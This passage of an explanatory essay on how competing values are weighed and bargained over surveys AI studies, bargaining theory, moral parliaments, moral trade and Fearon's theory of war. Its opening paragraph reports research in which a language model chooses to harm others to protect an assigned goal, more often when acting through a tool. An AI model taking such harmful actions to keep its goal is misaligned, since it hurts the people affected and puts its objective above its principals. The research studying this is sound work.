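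Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, found more weighing of one value against another in the one model they studied. They assigned it a goal that it could protect only by harming others. It leaned more towards the harmful option when it judged the goal more important in separate comparisons, and less when it judged the harm more severe. A simple sum of the two judgments explained over half of the variation between conflicts, and letting the effect of a goal depend on the particular harm explained little more. So this model mostly behaved like the one in the third row of the table, which adds up points. Even here, the rate of harmful choices depended on how the conflict was presented. It was higher when the model had to act through a software tool than when it described its action in words, and much lower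 when it had to discover the relevant facts for itself.

### One signal for many conflicts

The studies so far infer priorities from what models write. Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, looked for them in a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. They wrote a constitution covering ten values in 26 clauses: ten principles, twelve priority rules and four rules for special cases. They also wrote 259 requests that each put two values in conflict without naming them. In one, a user wants to knock down a wasp nest above the front door that night, which sets helpfulness against harmlessness.

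The model answered each request under two versions of the constitution, which were identical except that one put avoiding harm first and the other put completing the task first. Another language model scored every response from 0 to 100 on how well it preserved each value, and the difference between the two scores determined which value had taken priority.

Che and Wu then tried to predict the winner from the activations. Their method gives each value *i* a fixed number, its loading λ*ᵢ*, and reduces the activations to a signal *z* that all the values share. In the simplest version, *z* is a single number, and the predicted margin of value *i* over value *j* is

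(λ*ᵢ* − λ*ⱼ*) × *z*.

Suppose the loadings are 0.5 for harmlessness, 0.3 for honesty and −0.4 for helpfulness, and *z* is 2 for some request. Harmlessness then beats helpfulness by 1.8, and honesty beats helpfulness by 1.4. The formula also implies that harmlessness beats honesty by 0.4, although nobody has supplied an example of that conflict. If *z* is −2 for another request, all three results reverse.

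Accuracy here is the chance that the method rates a randomly chosen response that broke the priority rule as riskier than a randomly chosen response that kept it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. In tests with the 26-clause constitution on Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model, predictions from the activations scored 0.865 before the model began its response, averaged over five pairs of values. A program that used only the words of the request and which value the rule favoured scored 0.699. With the full response available, the activations scored 0.897 and the program scored 0.841. The shared signal came from other pairs of values, but examples of the tested pair helped to choose which layer of the network to read and how to convert the signal into a probability.

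A harder test used no labelled examples of the pair of values being tested and replaced the constitution with a single instruction. The average score across five models ranged from 0.69 to 0.81. The method worked best when one of the values was helpfulness or the user's autonomy, and was weaker when two protective values conflicted, such as fairness and privacy. The shared signal therefore seems to track mainly whether the model goes along with the user or holds back. It is more than a signal to refuse, because most of its predictive power remained after Che and Wu removed the direction associated with refusals from the activations.

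They also changed the signal directly by pushing the activations of Qwen2.5-7B one way and then the other. Across eight pairs of values, this moved the average outcome by 42.8 points on a scale from −100 to 100, while random pushes moved it by 3.2. This shows that the model's behaviour is sensitive to the signal, although the model may not normally use it to settle conflicts.

A second signal changed the scores by at most 0.017, whereas tracking ten competing subagents might be expected to require several signals. The results fit a single scale from compliance to caution better than a separate subagent for each value. They cannot rule out such subagents, because a network may contain structure that is not needed to predict these outcomes. But they are the strongest evidence so far that different value conflicts share a common scale inside a model, which a ranking requires.

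### Several voices in one chain of reasoning

A model can consider several positions before it favours one value. Reasoning models make this easier to study because they write out their working before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) compared the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B with ordinary models from the same families on 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects.

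Another model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, checked the reasoning for signs of conversation, including asking and answering a question, shifting to a different approach, and reconciling conflicting views. The table gives the percentage-point increase in the share of texts containing each sign, after adjusting for the problem and the length of the text.

| Mark of conversation | DeepSeek-R1 compared with DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B compared with Qwen-2.5-32B |
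|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 34.5 | 45.9 |
| Shift of perspective | 21.3 | 37.8 |
| Reconciliation | 19.1 | 34.4 |

Kim and colleagues looked for distinct voices by asking the judging model how many perspectives a text contained. The model then filled in a short personality questionnaire for each perspective, described its expertise and assigned every word of the text to one of them. When DeepSeek-R1 rewrote the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", the judging model found seven voices. One proposed new phrasings, and another objected that "deep-seated" added an idea missing from the original.

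The voices in the reasoning models differed more in personality and expertise than those in the ordinary models. The largest gap was in neuroticism, where the standard deviation across voices was higher by 0.57 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.83 for QwQ-32B. But the voices were more alike in conscientiousness, where the standard deviation was lower by 0.29 and 0.40. The average distance in meaning between descriptions of the voices' expertise was greater by 0.18 and 0.25.

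The judge's reliability is a weak point. Kim and colleagues tested it on transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its speaker counts had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the true counts, and it assigned 82 percent of the words correctly when there were two speakers. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test does not show whether the judge would also find several in the notes of one person who keeps changing her mind. A line like "Wait, that can't be right" could be one voice interrupting another or a single reasoner catching a mistake.

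The researchers amplified the conversation in a smaller model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's output. They found a pattern in its activations that goes with expressions of surprise such as "Oh!" in dialogue, and strengthened it while the model solved arithmetic puzzles. In one puzzle, the model must make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 percent, and the model's reasoning contained more questions, disagreements and changes of approach. Reversing the pattern lowered accuracy to 23.8 percent.

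Conversation may explain only part of that gain. Strengthening a random conversational pattern improved accuracy by only about 4 percentage points more than strengthening a random non-conversational one. Strengthening the surprise pattern also made the model check its results against the target much more often. Someone who says "oh" during a calculation has usually noticed an error, so the pattern may help mainly by prompting the model to recheck its work.

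A training experiment gives better evidence that dialogue is useful. Kim and colleagues rewarded a small model only for correct answers in the right format, yet its reasoning still developed more questions and more conflict between perspectives. Models first trained on written dialogues also learned faster than models first trained on monologues about the same problems. One dialogue-trained model reached 40 percent accuracy after 150 steps, compared with about 18 percent for its monologue-trained counterpart.

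These results support the claim that reasoning models can represent several viewpoints, at least in what they write, but they are not evidence of several value systems. The judge distinguished the voices by personality and expertise, and on most of these problems all the voices were seeking the same correct answer. They resemble the two advisers in Bisin and Iantchev's model, who disagree about the best action but have no interests of their own. Reconciliation here means combining ideas about a problem, without any voice giving up something it wants. In the training experiment, conflict increased but reconciliation hardly did, and the researchers concluded that the approaches competed instead of forming an effective team.

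### The test that is missing

None of these experiments could have detected bargaining. Zhang and colleagues and Che and Wu both acknowledge that they studied isolated conflicts between two values. In the office example, this would mean asking about the addresses in one conversation and the logs in another. A model whose values bargain would leave the addresses out and keep the logs, and an observer would attribute both choices to caution about changing anything.

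*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) proves a related result about people. If someone wants an automated rule to treat groups proportionately, whom the rule should favour in one case depends on whom it favours in the others. Asking this person about one case at a time can miss that concern. For the most strongly linked preferences, no number of such questions will reveal it, even to a researcher who suspects it is there. The same reasoning should apply to a model. If its choice on one question depends on its choice on another, experiments that present one question at a time will not find the link.

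Their result also shows that a link between matters is not enough to establish bargaining, because a model might have a single preference for balance and let each value win in turn. Changing a fallback point can distinguish the two. Suppose the visitor logs will soon be deleted automatically, so deleting them now is worth only 0.5 to privacy. Privacy would still lose 1 from the addresses, so the exchange would leave it worse off. If the values are bargaining, privacy should now veto the exchange, whereas a model that takes turns between its values would still make it.

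Even a model that passed this test might only be imitating a negotiation, since its training text contains many of them. Researchers would also need to find parts inside the model that respond to separate stakes and influence the outcome. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives a mathematical way to describe such parts, but this does not show that a given model has them. Experiments in which separate language-model agents negotiate with each other do not answer the question, because the experimenters set up the separate parties themselves.

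A search found no tests of bargaining between value systems inside a single model. Evidence does support the claims that models rank some values above others, in an order that can change with the setting, and that reasoning models write from several viewpoints. But it is not yet known whether any model contains value systems that bargain with each other, so language models do not yet provide evidence for theories of bargaining within a mind.

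## Trade between value systems and the division of the gains

People and organisations with different values often make deals, though nobody has yet observed values bargaining inside a language model. Suppose that a conservation trust and a farming cooperative jointly own a wood and a meadow, and that each controls half of both. The trust values the whole wood at 8 and the whole meadow at 2. The cooperative values the wood at 4, for its timber, and the meadow at 6. If value is proportional to area, each party's share is worth 5 to it, so the fallback point, where they make no deal, is (5, 5).

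Now the trust swaps its half of the meadow for the cooperative's half of the wood. The trust loses 1 and gains 4, while the cooperative loses 2 and gains 3, so the payoffs rise to (8, 6). Both gain because they disagree about how much meadow a piece of wood is worth. If both had the trust's values, no exchange could help one without hurting the other.

### Three rules for dividing the gain

The cooperative might still object to the terms, since the trust could return part of the wood and remain well above its fallback. Each sixteenth of the wood is worth 0.5 to the trust and 0.25 to the cooperative. All the deals below are on the Pareto frontier, and both parties prefer any of them to no deal.

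| Wood that goes to the cooperative | Trust's payoff | Cooperative's payoff | Sum of payoffs | Product of gains over (5, 5) | Share of largest possible gain (trust, cooperative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 6 | 14 | 3 | 90%, 40% |
| 1/16 | 7.5 | 6.25 | 13.75 | 3.125 | 75%, 50% |
| 2/16 | 7 | 6.5 | 13.5 | 3 | 60%, 60% |
| 3/16 | 6.5 | 6.75 | 13.25 | 2.625 | 45%, 70% |

One possible rule is to choose the largest sum, which gives (8, 6). But the sum depends on the units, which are arbitrary. If the cooperative multiplied all its numbers by ten, the rule would give the cooperative as much land as the trust would accept, leaving the trust at 5 with no gain.

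The mathematician John Nash proposed a different rule in 1950. The Nash bargaining solution is the outcome with the largest product of gains over the fallback point, here 2.5 × 1.25, which gives (7.5, 6.25). Nash proved that only this rule satisfies four axioms:

- The outcome is on the Pareto frontier.
- If the parties' positions are exactly alike, they gain equally.
- A change in the zero or the unit of a party's utility function does not change the deal.
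- If some options disappear, but the fallback point and the chosen deal remain, the choice stays the same.

The last axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives, is the most disputed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention the objection that a party's aspirations may reasonably depend on the best result it could have had, even if nobody expected it to get it.

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky built such aspirations into their 1975 rule. It selects the point on the frontier where both parties receive the same fraction of the most they could gain without pushing the other below its fallback. In the example, the maximum gain is 3.33 for the trust and 2.5 for the cooperative. Each receives 60 percent of its maximum, and the outcome is (7, 6.5).

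The two rules respond differently when options change. Suppose a planning law excludes every deal worth more than 6.5 to the cooperative. The Nash outcome stays at (7.5, 6.25), but the Kalai-Smorodinsky outcome moves from (7, 6.5) to about (7.63, 6.18). It moves because the cooperative's best possible payoff has fallen, even though the law still allows the deal at (7, 6.5).

Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced Nash's last axiom with monotonicity. Suppose new options let one party get at least as much as before for any given payoff to the other, and the other's best possible result is unchanged. Monotonicity requires that the party with the improved options not end up worse off. Nash's rule can violate this. Suppose two parties could each gain at most 1, and their best joint deal gives each 0.75. Then a new deal becomes available that gives the first party 1 and the second 0.7. The second party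 could now get more than before for almost any given gain to the first, but Nash's rule picks the new deal, which leaves the second party with less. Both axioms sound reasonable, but no rule that meets Nash's other three requirements can satisfy both. Two parties could therefore agree about every fact and still disagree about which division is fair.

### What a threat is worth

Both rules start from the fallback point, so each party has a reason to change it. Suppose the trust can close the track that both parties use to reach their land. Without a deal, closing it would reduce the trust's payoff from 5 to 4 and the cooperative's from 5 to 2. If the cooperative believes the trust would close the track without a deal, the fallback point becomes (4, 2).

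Keeping the whole wood now gives the trust and the cooperative a gain of 4 each over the fallback, for a product of 16. Returning a sixteenth of the wood would give gains of 3.5 and 4.25, for a product of 14.875. The Nash outcome therefore moves from (7.5, 6.25) to (8, 6). The trust has gained 0.5 and the cooperative has lost 0.25, and the track is still open.

Carrying out the threat would hurt both parties, but making it benefits the trust because the cooperative would be hurt more. Starting from the original fallback, any threat improves the trust's deal if the cooperative would lose more than half as much as the trust would. The threshold is one half because each slice of wood they trade is worth half as much to the cooperative as to the trust.

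The Kalai-Smorodinsky outcome also moves in the trust's favour, to about (7.69, 6.15). A rule that ignored the fallback would remove the incentive to threaten, but a party might then receive less than it could get alone and refuse to take part. The outcome with the largest sum happens to be acceptable to both parties in this example, and it gives the trust 8.

Threats from both sides need not cancel out. If only the cooperative could make a threat, and that threat moved the fallback to (2, 4), the Nash outcome would be (7, 6.5). If both sides could make their threats and the resulting losses added up, the fallback would be (1, 1), and the outcome would again be the trust's (8, 6).

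This assumes that the cooperative believes the threat. Once talks have failed, the trust would lose 1 and gain nothing by closing the track, so the cooperative may ignore the threat. In 1953 Nash extended his theory to parties who choose their threats before they bargain, but he assumed that they would have to carry out those threats if the talks failed.

### A parliament of moral theories

Philosophers have applied the same ideas to a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Many favour maximising expected choiceworthiness, which means that she weights each theory's score for an option by her confidence in the theory and chooses the option with the highest total. This is a weighted version of choosing the largest sum, so it requires a common unit, which the theories may not have. A theory she thinks very unlikely can also dominate her decisions if it assigns them enormous stakes,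 a problem critics call fanaticism. For example, someone with a tiny suspicion that killing an insect is as bad as killing a person might have to organise her life around not killing insects.

In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021), Newberry and Ord develop an alternative that the philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested in 2006. The person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her confidence in it. The delegates negotiate and then vote. Newberry and Ord favour proportional chances voting, in which an option with 30 percent of the votes has a 30 percent chance of winning.

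This system gives even a majority a reason to compromise. Suppose one theory has 60 delegates and another has 40. Each theory's favourite option is worth 1 to it and 0 to the other, while a compromise is worth 0.7 to both. Under ordinary majority voting, the majority can impose its favourite. Under proportional chances, if everyone votes for their favourite, the majority expects 0.6 and the minority expects 0.4, so both do better by supporting the compromise. If the majority had more than 70 of the 100 delegates, it would refuse, because it would expect more than 0.7 without a deal.

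The agreement is also a prisoner's dilemma. The larger party expects 0.88 if it promises to vote for the compromise and then votes for its favourite, and the smaller party expects 0.82 if it does the same. If delegates could break their promises, the parliament would therefore tend to return to the lottery.

Proportional chances also make threats possible. Ten delegates out of a hundred could threaten to vote for whatever the other ninety find most horrifying unless they receive concessions. That option would have a one-in-ten chance of winning, so the ninety would have a reason to agree. Fixing the number of delegates stops a theory from gaining influence by exaggerating the stakes, but not from gaining it through threats.

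A real lottery would sometimes select an option that hardly any delegate supports. To avoid this, Newberry and Ord have the delegates negotiate believing that a lottery will follow, and then choose the option with the most votes. Human legislators would soon notice the deception, but the theory can assume that imaginary delegates don't. It is harder to see how this would work in a mind whose parts share a memory.

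Newberry and Ord illustrate the parliament with Kira, who is choosing dinner. She would enjoy pork pie most, then linguine with clams, then lentil curry. Forty of her delegates care only about human welfare. Thirty also care about pigs but consider clams negligible, ten care about all animals, and twenty follow a rule against eating pork. Newberry and Ord expect curry to win, since no delegate strongly objects to it.

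That prediction seems doubtful if dinner is the only question before the parliament. Curry is the last choice of the forty delegates who count only human welfare, and the thirty who ignore clams slightly prefer the linguine. Neither group has much reason to switch to curry unless it gets something in return. The ten delegates who object to both pork and clams could offer their votes on other matters, but only if the parliament decides several questions together.

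### One decision at a time, or all at once

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show how much can depend on whether decisions are combined. Their example is Jenny, who is equally confident in total utilitarianism and in commonsense morality. She must either kill one person or let two die. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one person, but commonsense morality strongly forbids it. In a separate decision, she must give $1 million either to reducing the risk of human extinction, which utilitarianism strongly favours, or to helping homeless people, which commonsense morality slightly favours.

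Letting the two die and funding the work on extinction scores 9 under both theories, on a scale from −10 to 10. If Jenny considers the two decisions together, Nash's rule can lead her to this combination, which follows each theory on the decision that matters more under that theory. If she considers them separately, the rule requires her to flip a fair coin for each, and the average score under each theory is 0.

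Jenny could avoid such losses completely only by settling every decision of her life in one negotiation, which is impossible. Newberry and Ord acknowledge the same dilemma for their parliament and recommend using common sense to choose which questions to put before it. This does not settle how many good compromises a person would miss.

Separate votes can also contradict each other. Suppose three theories have equal numbers of delegates. The first ranks three options in the order 1, 2, 3, the second in the order 2, 3, 1, and the third in the order 3, 1, 2. Two thirds of the delegates prefer option 1 to option 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. Whichever option the person chooses, most of her parliament prefers a particular alternative.

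### How to count theories

Someone who follows the theory she finds most likely must decide what counts as one theory. Newberry and Ord imagine a person who is 90 percent confident in utilitarianism and 10 percent confident in egoism. If she divides utilitarianism into ten versions and gives each 9 percent, egoism becomes the theory she finds most likely. The parliament avoids this problem when the versions agree about the choice she faces, because ninety utilitarian delegates have ninety votes whether they form one party or ten.

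Nash's original rule has no such protection. If the trust entered the negotiations as two identical parties, its gain would count twice in the product, and the outcome would move from (7.5, 6.25) to (8, 6). The trust achieved the same outcome by threatening to close the track.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore use a weighted version of the rule, which maximises

(*u*ₐ − *d*ₐ)^*p* × (*u*ᵦ − *d*ᵦ)^(1 − *p*).

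Here *u* is a theory's payoff from the deal, *d* is its fallback, and *p* is the person's confidence in theory A. If she splits A into two identical copies, the copies divide the exponent *p* between them and the result does not change.

Separate agents have no obvious equivalent of *p*. Under Nash's unweighted rule, the outcome could depend on whether Uzbekistan and Kazakhstan negotiate over the Syr Darya as one party or as two. The parties could be weighted by population, wealth or military strength, but they would have to bargain over that choice too.

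### A fallback for moral theories

Suppose the wood and meadow now have a single owner, who is equally torn between the trust's values and the cooperative's. As with Jane's savings, somebody has to choose the fallback. One fallback that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider is to let a randomly chosen theory decide everything, which gives each side an even chance of 10 or 0. The average is (5, 5), so Nash's rule again gives (7.5, 6.25). Another is the worst result that each theory gets anywhere on the frontier. This is (0, 0), and the outcome becomes (8, 6), even though the owner's values and degrees of confidence are the same as before.

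The fallback can even depend on an option that nobody would choose. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Abdullah, who must choose between four grant applications. He is unsure whether to count the welfare of all sentient creatures or only humans.

| Proposal | Score if all sentient creatures count | Score if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
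| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose Abdullah is equally confident in both theories and uses the worst available score under each as the fallback. Without the rat proposal, the fallback is (10, 0), and eradicating the disease has the largest product, 5 × 9 = 45. With the rat proposal, the fallback is (−50, 0), and cash has the largest product, 60 × 10 = 600, compared with 65 × 9 = 585 for eradication. Abdullah would switch from eradication to cash because of a proposal he was certain to reject.

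To prevent this, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest looking for the worst scores only on the Pareto frontier, which leaves out the rats. That solves Abdullah's problem, but it gives no reason to prefer the frontier's worst point to a random choice of theory or to doing nothing.

Another approach gives each theory its own share of the resources, as in the proportional split of Jane's savings. Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022) also lets theories bargain from such shares. Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* discusses a proposal under which a donor gives 60 percent of her donations to global health. According to Kaczmarek and colleagues, philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way.

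Ownership provides a definite fallback, as it did for the trust and the cooperative when each controlled half the land. Dividing ownership works well for money and time, but Jenny cannot give one theory 50 percent of the decision whether to kill someone. The approach also assumes that confidence in a theory entitles that theory to resources, which someone who favours maximising expected choiceworthiness would deny.

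Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise another worry, which concerns people who want to divide a donation between two causes. When the value of a donation is proportional to its size, Nash's rule is indifferent between dividing the money and flipping a suitably weighted coin to decide which cause gets all of it. Most people who want to divide the money would probably dislike the coin flip. In 2019 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness, but in the published version of their paper they call the comparison an open question. A person can use bargaining theory to divide the gains once she has set a fallback, but the theory does not yet specify which fallback to set.

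### Moral trade between people

Two people usually have a more natural fallback, which is what each would have done anyway. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. He imagines Victoria, a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, and Paul, who gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty and sees nothing wrong with eating meat. She agrees to give 1 percent of her income to fight poverty if he becomes a vegetarian. Each makes a small sacrifice for a result they value more. In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, Pelc (2025) formalises the idea and distinguishes moral tastes from ordinary consumer tastes.

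People who directly oppose each other can also trade. In Ord's second example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. They agree to send both sums to Oxfam, a charity they both support. Such a trade can work even if the campaigns aren't equally effective. Suppose Rebecca thinks her campaign uses money twice as well as Christopher's. Without a deal, his donation would cancel half of hers, so the two donations together would be worth $500 to her cause. With the deal, $2,000 goes to Oxfam. She gains if she values a dollar to Oxfam more than 25 cents to her own campaign.

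Some choices are harder to divide. Two friends might achieve more this Sunday by working together on one of their projects, but each would rather work alone than help with the other's. Ord suggests that they flip a coin, or that the friend whose project they choose redirects some donations to a charity the other prefers. If the opportunity comes up every week, they can take turns.

Several websites have tried to organise moral trade. Some helped voters in different states swap votes in the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004. In 2000, a supporter of Al Gore in a safe state could vote for Ralph Nader, who needed 5 percent of the national vote to qualify for federal funding, while a Nader supporter in a swing state voted for Gore. In 2012, a site called Repledge planned to match donations to the two main parties and send the money to charity instead. It closed before making any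 trades, probably because of unresolved legal questions.

Ord identifies two kinds of trust that such deals require. Factual trust is confidence that the other party is keeping the agreement, and receipts, regular checks or a deposit can strengthen it. Counterfactual trust is confidence that the other party would have acted differently without the agreement, which in bargaining terms is trust about the fallback point. If Paul was about to give up meat anyway, Victoria gains nothing from the deal. No contract can establish what Paul would have done otherwise, and he may not know himself.

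This gives people a reason to make their fallback look worse than it is, or to actually make it worse. Ord notes that someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. He expects the problem to limit itself, because people would withdraw their offers if they believed the offers did more harm than good. That answer is reasonable when the bad behaviour is only a bid for payment, but it is much weaker against a credible threat, because the cooperative cannot keep the track open by refusing to negotiate.

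A moral trade improves the world only by the standards of those who make it. The voters who swapped Gore and Nader votes preferred both men to George W. Bush, so every successful swap was a loss for Bush's supporters. Ord thinks trades that make things worse overall are unlikely to predominate if people of all views take part, but that depends on everyone having something to offer.

### When trade serves most values

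In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider how far moral trade could go in a future with immense wealth and highly capable AI. They expect AI advisers to find many more possible deals and make them easier to reach, and they suggest that superintelligence could make contracts unbreakable. In one of their examples, a majority with ordinary values trades with a minority of total utilitarians. The majority could turn the Milky Way into a world it considers almost ideal, and the utilitarians could have all the other galaxies within reach, so both groups would get nearly everything they wanted.

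This works because the majority cares little about distant galaxies. MacAskill and Moorhouse are less hopeful about values that are linear in resources, meaning that twice as many galaxies are always twice as good, and that give the distant future as much weight as the present. Two groups with such values may want the same galaxies for incompatible purposes, which would leave them, like two copies of the trust, with little or nothing to trade.

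Two groups with different values might find what MacAskill and Moorhouse call a hybrid good, which serves both values at once. If one group wants beings to be blissful and another wants them to be wise, a society of blissful and wise beings might be worth 0.9 to each group, compared with 0.5 if they divided the resources. Groups whose values seem similar may find this harder than groups with little in common. For example, two people who value the worship of different gods above all else cannot combine their aims, and each might trade more easily with an environmentalist.

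If people with linear values gain little from trade, what they achieve depends on how much they own before trading. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that altruists would be about ten times as common among people with roughly linear preferences as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand were an altruist of this kind, altruists would make up about one percent of those competing for the distant galaxies.

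The division also depends on when the bargain is made. Many people today have some wants that a moderate amount of wealth would satisfy. In a bargain made now, they might accept enough wealth to satisfy those wants and leave most of the resources in distant galaxies to others. Once they are rich, their remaining wants may be linear in resources, and the same bargaining rule would give them a larger share of the galaxies.

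MacAskill and Moorhouse also set political conditions. If a few people hold all the power, most values will have no one to trade on their behalf. A majority could ban goods that matter greatly to a minority. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares this to the criminalisation of MDMA and psychedelics, which someone who values only pleasure might consider the best goods money can buy.

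Threats may be the most serious risk to the gains from trade. Even if no threat is carried out, people too scrupulous to make threats can lose their resources by giving in to them. The damage is greater if some parties carry out their threats, perhaps to show that they mean them. On moral views that give suffering more weight than happiness, spending even a small share of the future's resources on carrying out threats could outweigh much of the good that trade achieved.

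MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that preventing such threats deserves great effort, but they doubt that all parties would accept a legal system that prevented them, or that it would last. The example of the wood and the meadow suggests one reason. Under Nash's rule, a ban on closing the track would leave the trust 0.5 worse off, so the trust would want compensation for agreeing. The cooperative could offer the last sixteenth of the wood, but then it would be no better off than under the threat. The two would agree on a ban more easily before either knew which of them would control the track.

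## Why value systems fight when a deal would be better

If the trust carried out its threat to close the track, both landowners would end up worse off than under any of the deals open to them. Yet people do carry out threats, and states do go to war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, called this the central puzzle about war. Both sides know beforehand that fighting will harm them, so they have a reason to agree to the likely outcome without fighting. Fearon set aside irrational leaders, and leaders who enjoy the gains of war while others suffer the harm, and asked how war could still happen without them.

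### The room for a deal

Suppose that states A and B dispute a prize worth 1 to each. A would win a fight with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost each side 0.1. A can then expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from a fight, and B can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Any deal that gives A a share between 0.5 and 0.7 is at least as good for both. In general, if *p* is A's chance of winning and *c* is the cost to each side, A's share can lie anywhere between

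*p* − *c*ₐ and *p* + *c*ᵦ.

The width of this range is the two sides' combined costs of fighting, so a more destructive war leaves more room for agreement. Fearon measures these costs relative to the value of the prize, so *c* is large when two states have little to gain from beating each other, even if neither expects much damage.

Fearon's result depends on three assumptions. First, there is a true probability that A would win, even if nobody knows it. Second, neither side likes gambling for its own sake, so each would take half the prize for certain over an even chance of everything or nothing. (Fearon allows that Hitler may have been an exception.) Third, the two sides can divide the prize however they like.

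Several familiar explanations of war fail to solve the puzzle. One is that war breaks out when both sides expect to gain from it. Here A expects to gain 0.5 by fighting, but it would gain more from a settlement at 0.6. Another is that no world government exists to prevent war. That explains why a state is free to attack, but not why it would prefer attacking to a settlement.

The model has a rough counterpart inside a mind. In Henkel's model of two selves that compete for control, *p* would be the chance that one of them gets control of the evening, and *c* would be what the struggle wastes. Maria's interrupted dinners are part of that waste, and a fixed timetable would prevent them. But winning on Tuesday doesn't give either self control of Wednesday, while a war can decide who holds a province for decades.

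### Hidden strength and bluffing

Now suppose B thinks A's chance of winning is only 0.3. B expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from a fight, so it will offer A at most 0.4. A still wants at least 0.5, so no deal is possible. When both sides are optimistic, a deal is possible only if their estimates of A's chance differ by no more than the total value that fighting would destroy, here 0.2.

Patriotic feeling can distort such estimates, and military analysts can disagree about how a new weapon will perform. But on a strict definition of rationality, two rational parties with the same information reach the same estimate. Fearon therefore attributes rational disagreement to private information, for example about a state's weapons, its plans or its people's willingness to endure a long war. The disagreement can persist because A also has a motive to exaggerate. Otherwise, A could simply tell B what it knows.

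Suppose A is either strong, with a 0.6 chance of winning a fight, and needs a share of at least 0.5, or weak, with a 0.3 chance, and would settle for 0.2. A weak A would claim to be strong if that got it 0.5, so B learns nothing from the claim. B can be sure of avoiding a fight by offering 0.5, which leaves 0.5 for itself. If it offers 0.2, it keeps 0.8 when A is weak and gets 0.3 from a fight when A is strong. If B thinks there is a one-in-five chance that A is strong, the low offer gives it an average of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.7. B therefore makes the low offer, and one such dispute in five ends in a fight that neither side would have chosen if B had known A's strength.

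B behaves the same way in the four disputes that end peacefully. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, objected more generally that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. Explaining why a particular dispute led to war is then like explaining why a coin came up heads.

The competing brain systems in the model by Alonso and colleagues have the same incentive to exaggerate. A tired and hungry person, for example, may feel that every need is urgent. But in that model a coordinator divides the resources, so an exaggerated claim leads to a poor allocation rather than a fight. The comparison is weaker still for goals that a person is aware of. At noon Maria underestimates how much she will want her phone at dinner. She has made a bad forecast, which a year of spoiled dinners should have corrected, but no part of her knew better and hid it.

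### Deals that one side would break

Two sides can agree on all the facts and still fight if one of them would later have a reason to break a deal. Fearon uses such commitment problems to explain preventive war, in which a declining state attacks a rising one before the rising state grows too strong.

Suppose a prize of 1 is at stake this year and another next year, and a war now would settle who gets both. The war would reduce each side's total payoff by 0.1. Side A would win it with probability 0.3, but by next year A's chance of winning a new war would be 0.9.

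| | B's total | A's total |
|---|---|---|
| War this year | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| B gets 0.7 of the prize in both years | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| B gets everything this year and the most A would accept next year | 1.2 | 0.8 |

Both sides prefer the steady 70–30 split to war. But next year A could get 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 by fighting, so it would no longer accept 0.3, and B could get at most 0.2. B would therefore do better to attack now, even if A gave up all of this year's prize. A power able to enforce the 70–30 split would remove B's reason to attack.

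A's growing strength is not enough to cause the war. If A's chance of winning were going to rise only to 0.5, A could keep the peace by giving B 0.9 this year and half the prize next year. B would get 1.4 in total and A would get 0.6, and neither would gain by fighting next year. So the danger comes from large, rapid changes in power that leave the rising side unable to make a believable promise or to give enough in advance.

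An advantage from striking first can also make promises worthless. If either side would win with probability 0.7 by attacking without warning, each could expect 0.6 of the prize after the losses from fighting, and no division gives both of them that much. Strategic territory creates a similar problem. A state that hands over a mountain pass is easier to attack afterwards, so it has little reason to believe that its neighbour's first demand will be the last.

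Concessions can also change the balance of power inside a mind. Suppose Maria's firm offers her a partnership, and she considers working late for three years and then cutting back. After three years of praise and larger projects, her ambition will probably be stronger, and she may ignore the plan to cut back. Her care for her children may therefore make her resist the offer now, although she would welcome the plan if she could rely on it. The comparison with states fails because the losing goal may itself fade, in which case Maria would not much mind the broken promise, though her children would.

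### Prizes that cannot be divided

If the prize can't be divided, there may be no deal between 0.5 and 0.7. Fearon considers this a possible but less convincing explanation of war. A could take the whole prize and pay B 0.4. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. The parties can also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have done to share construction contracts.

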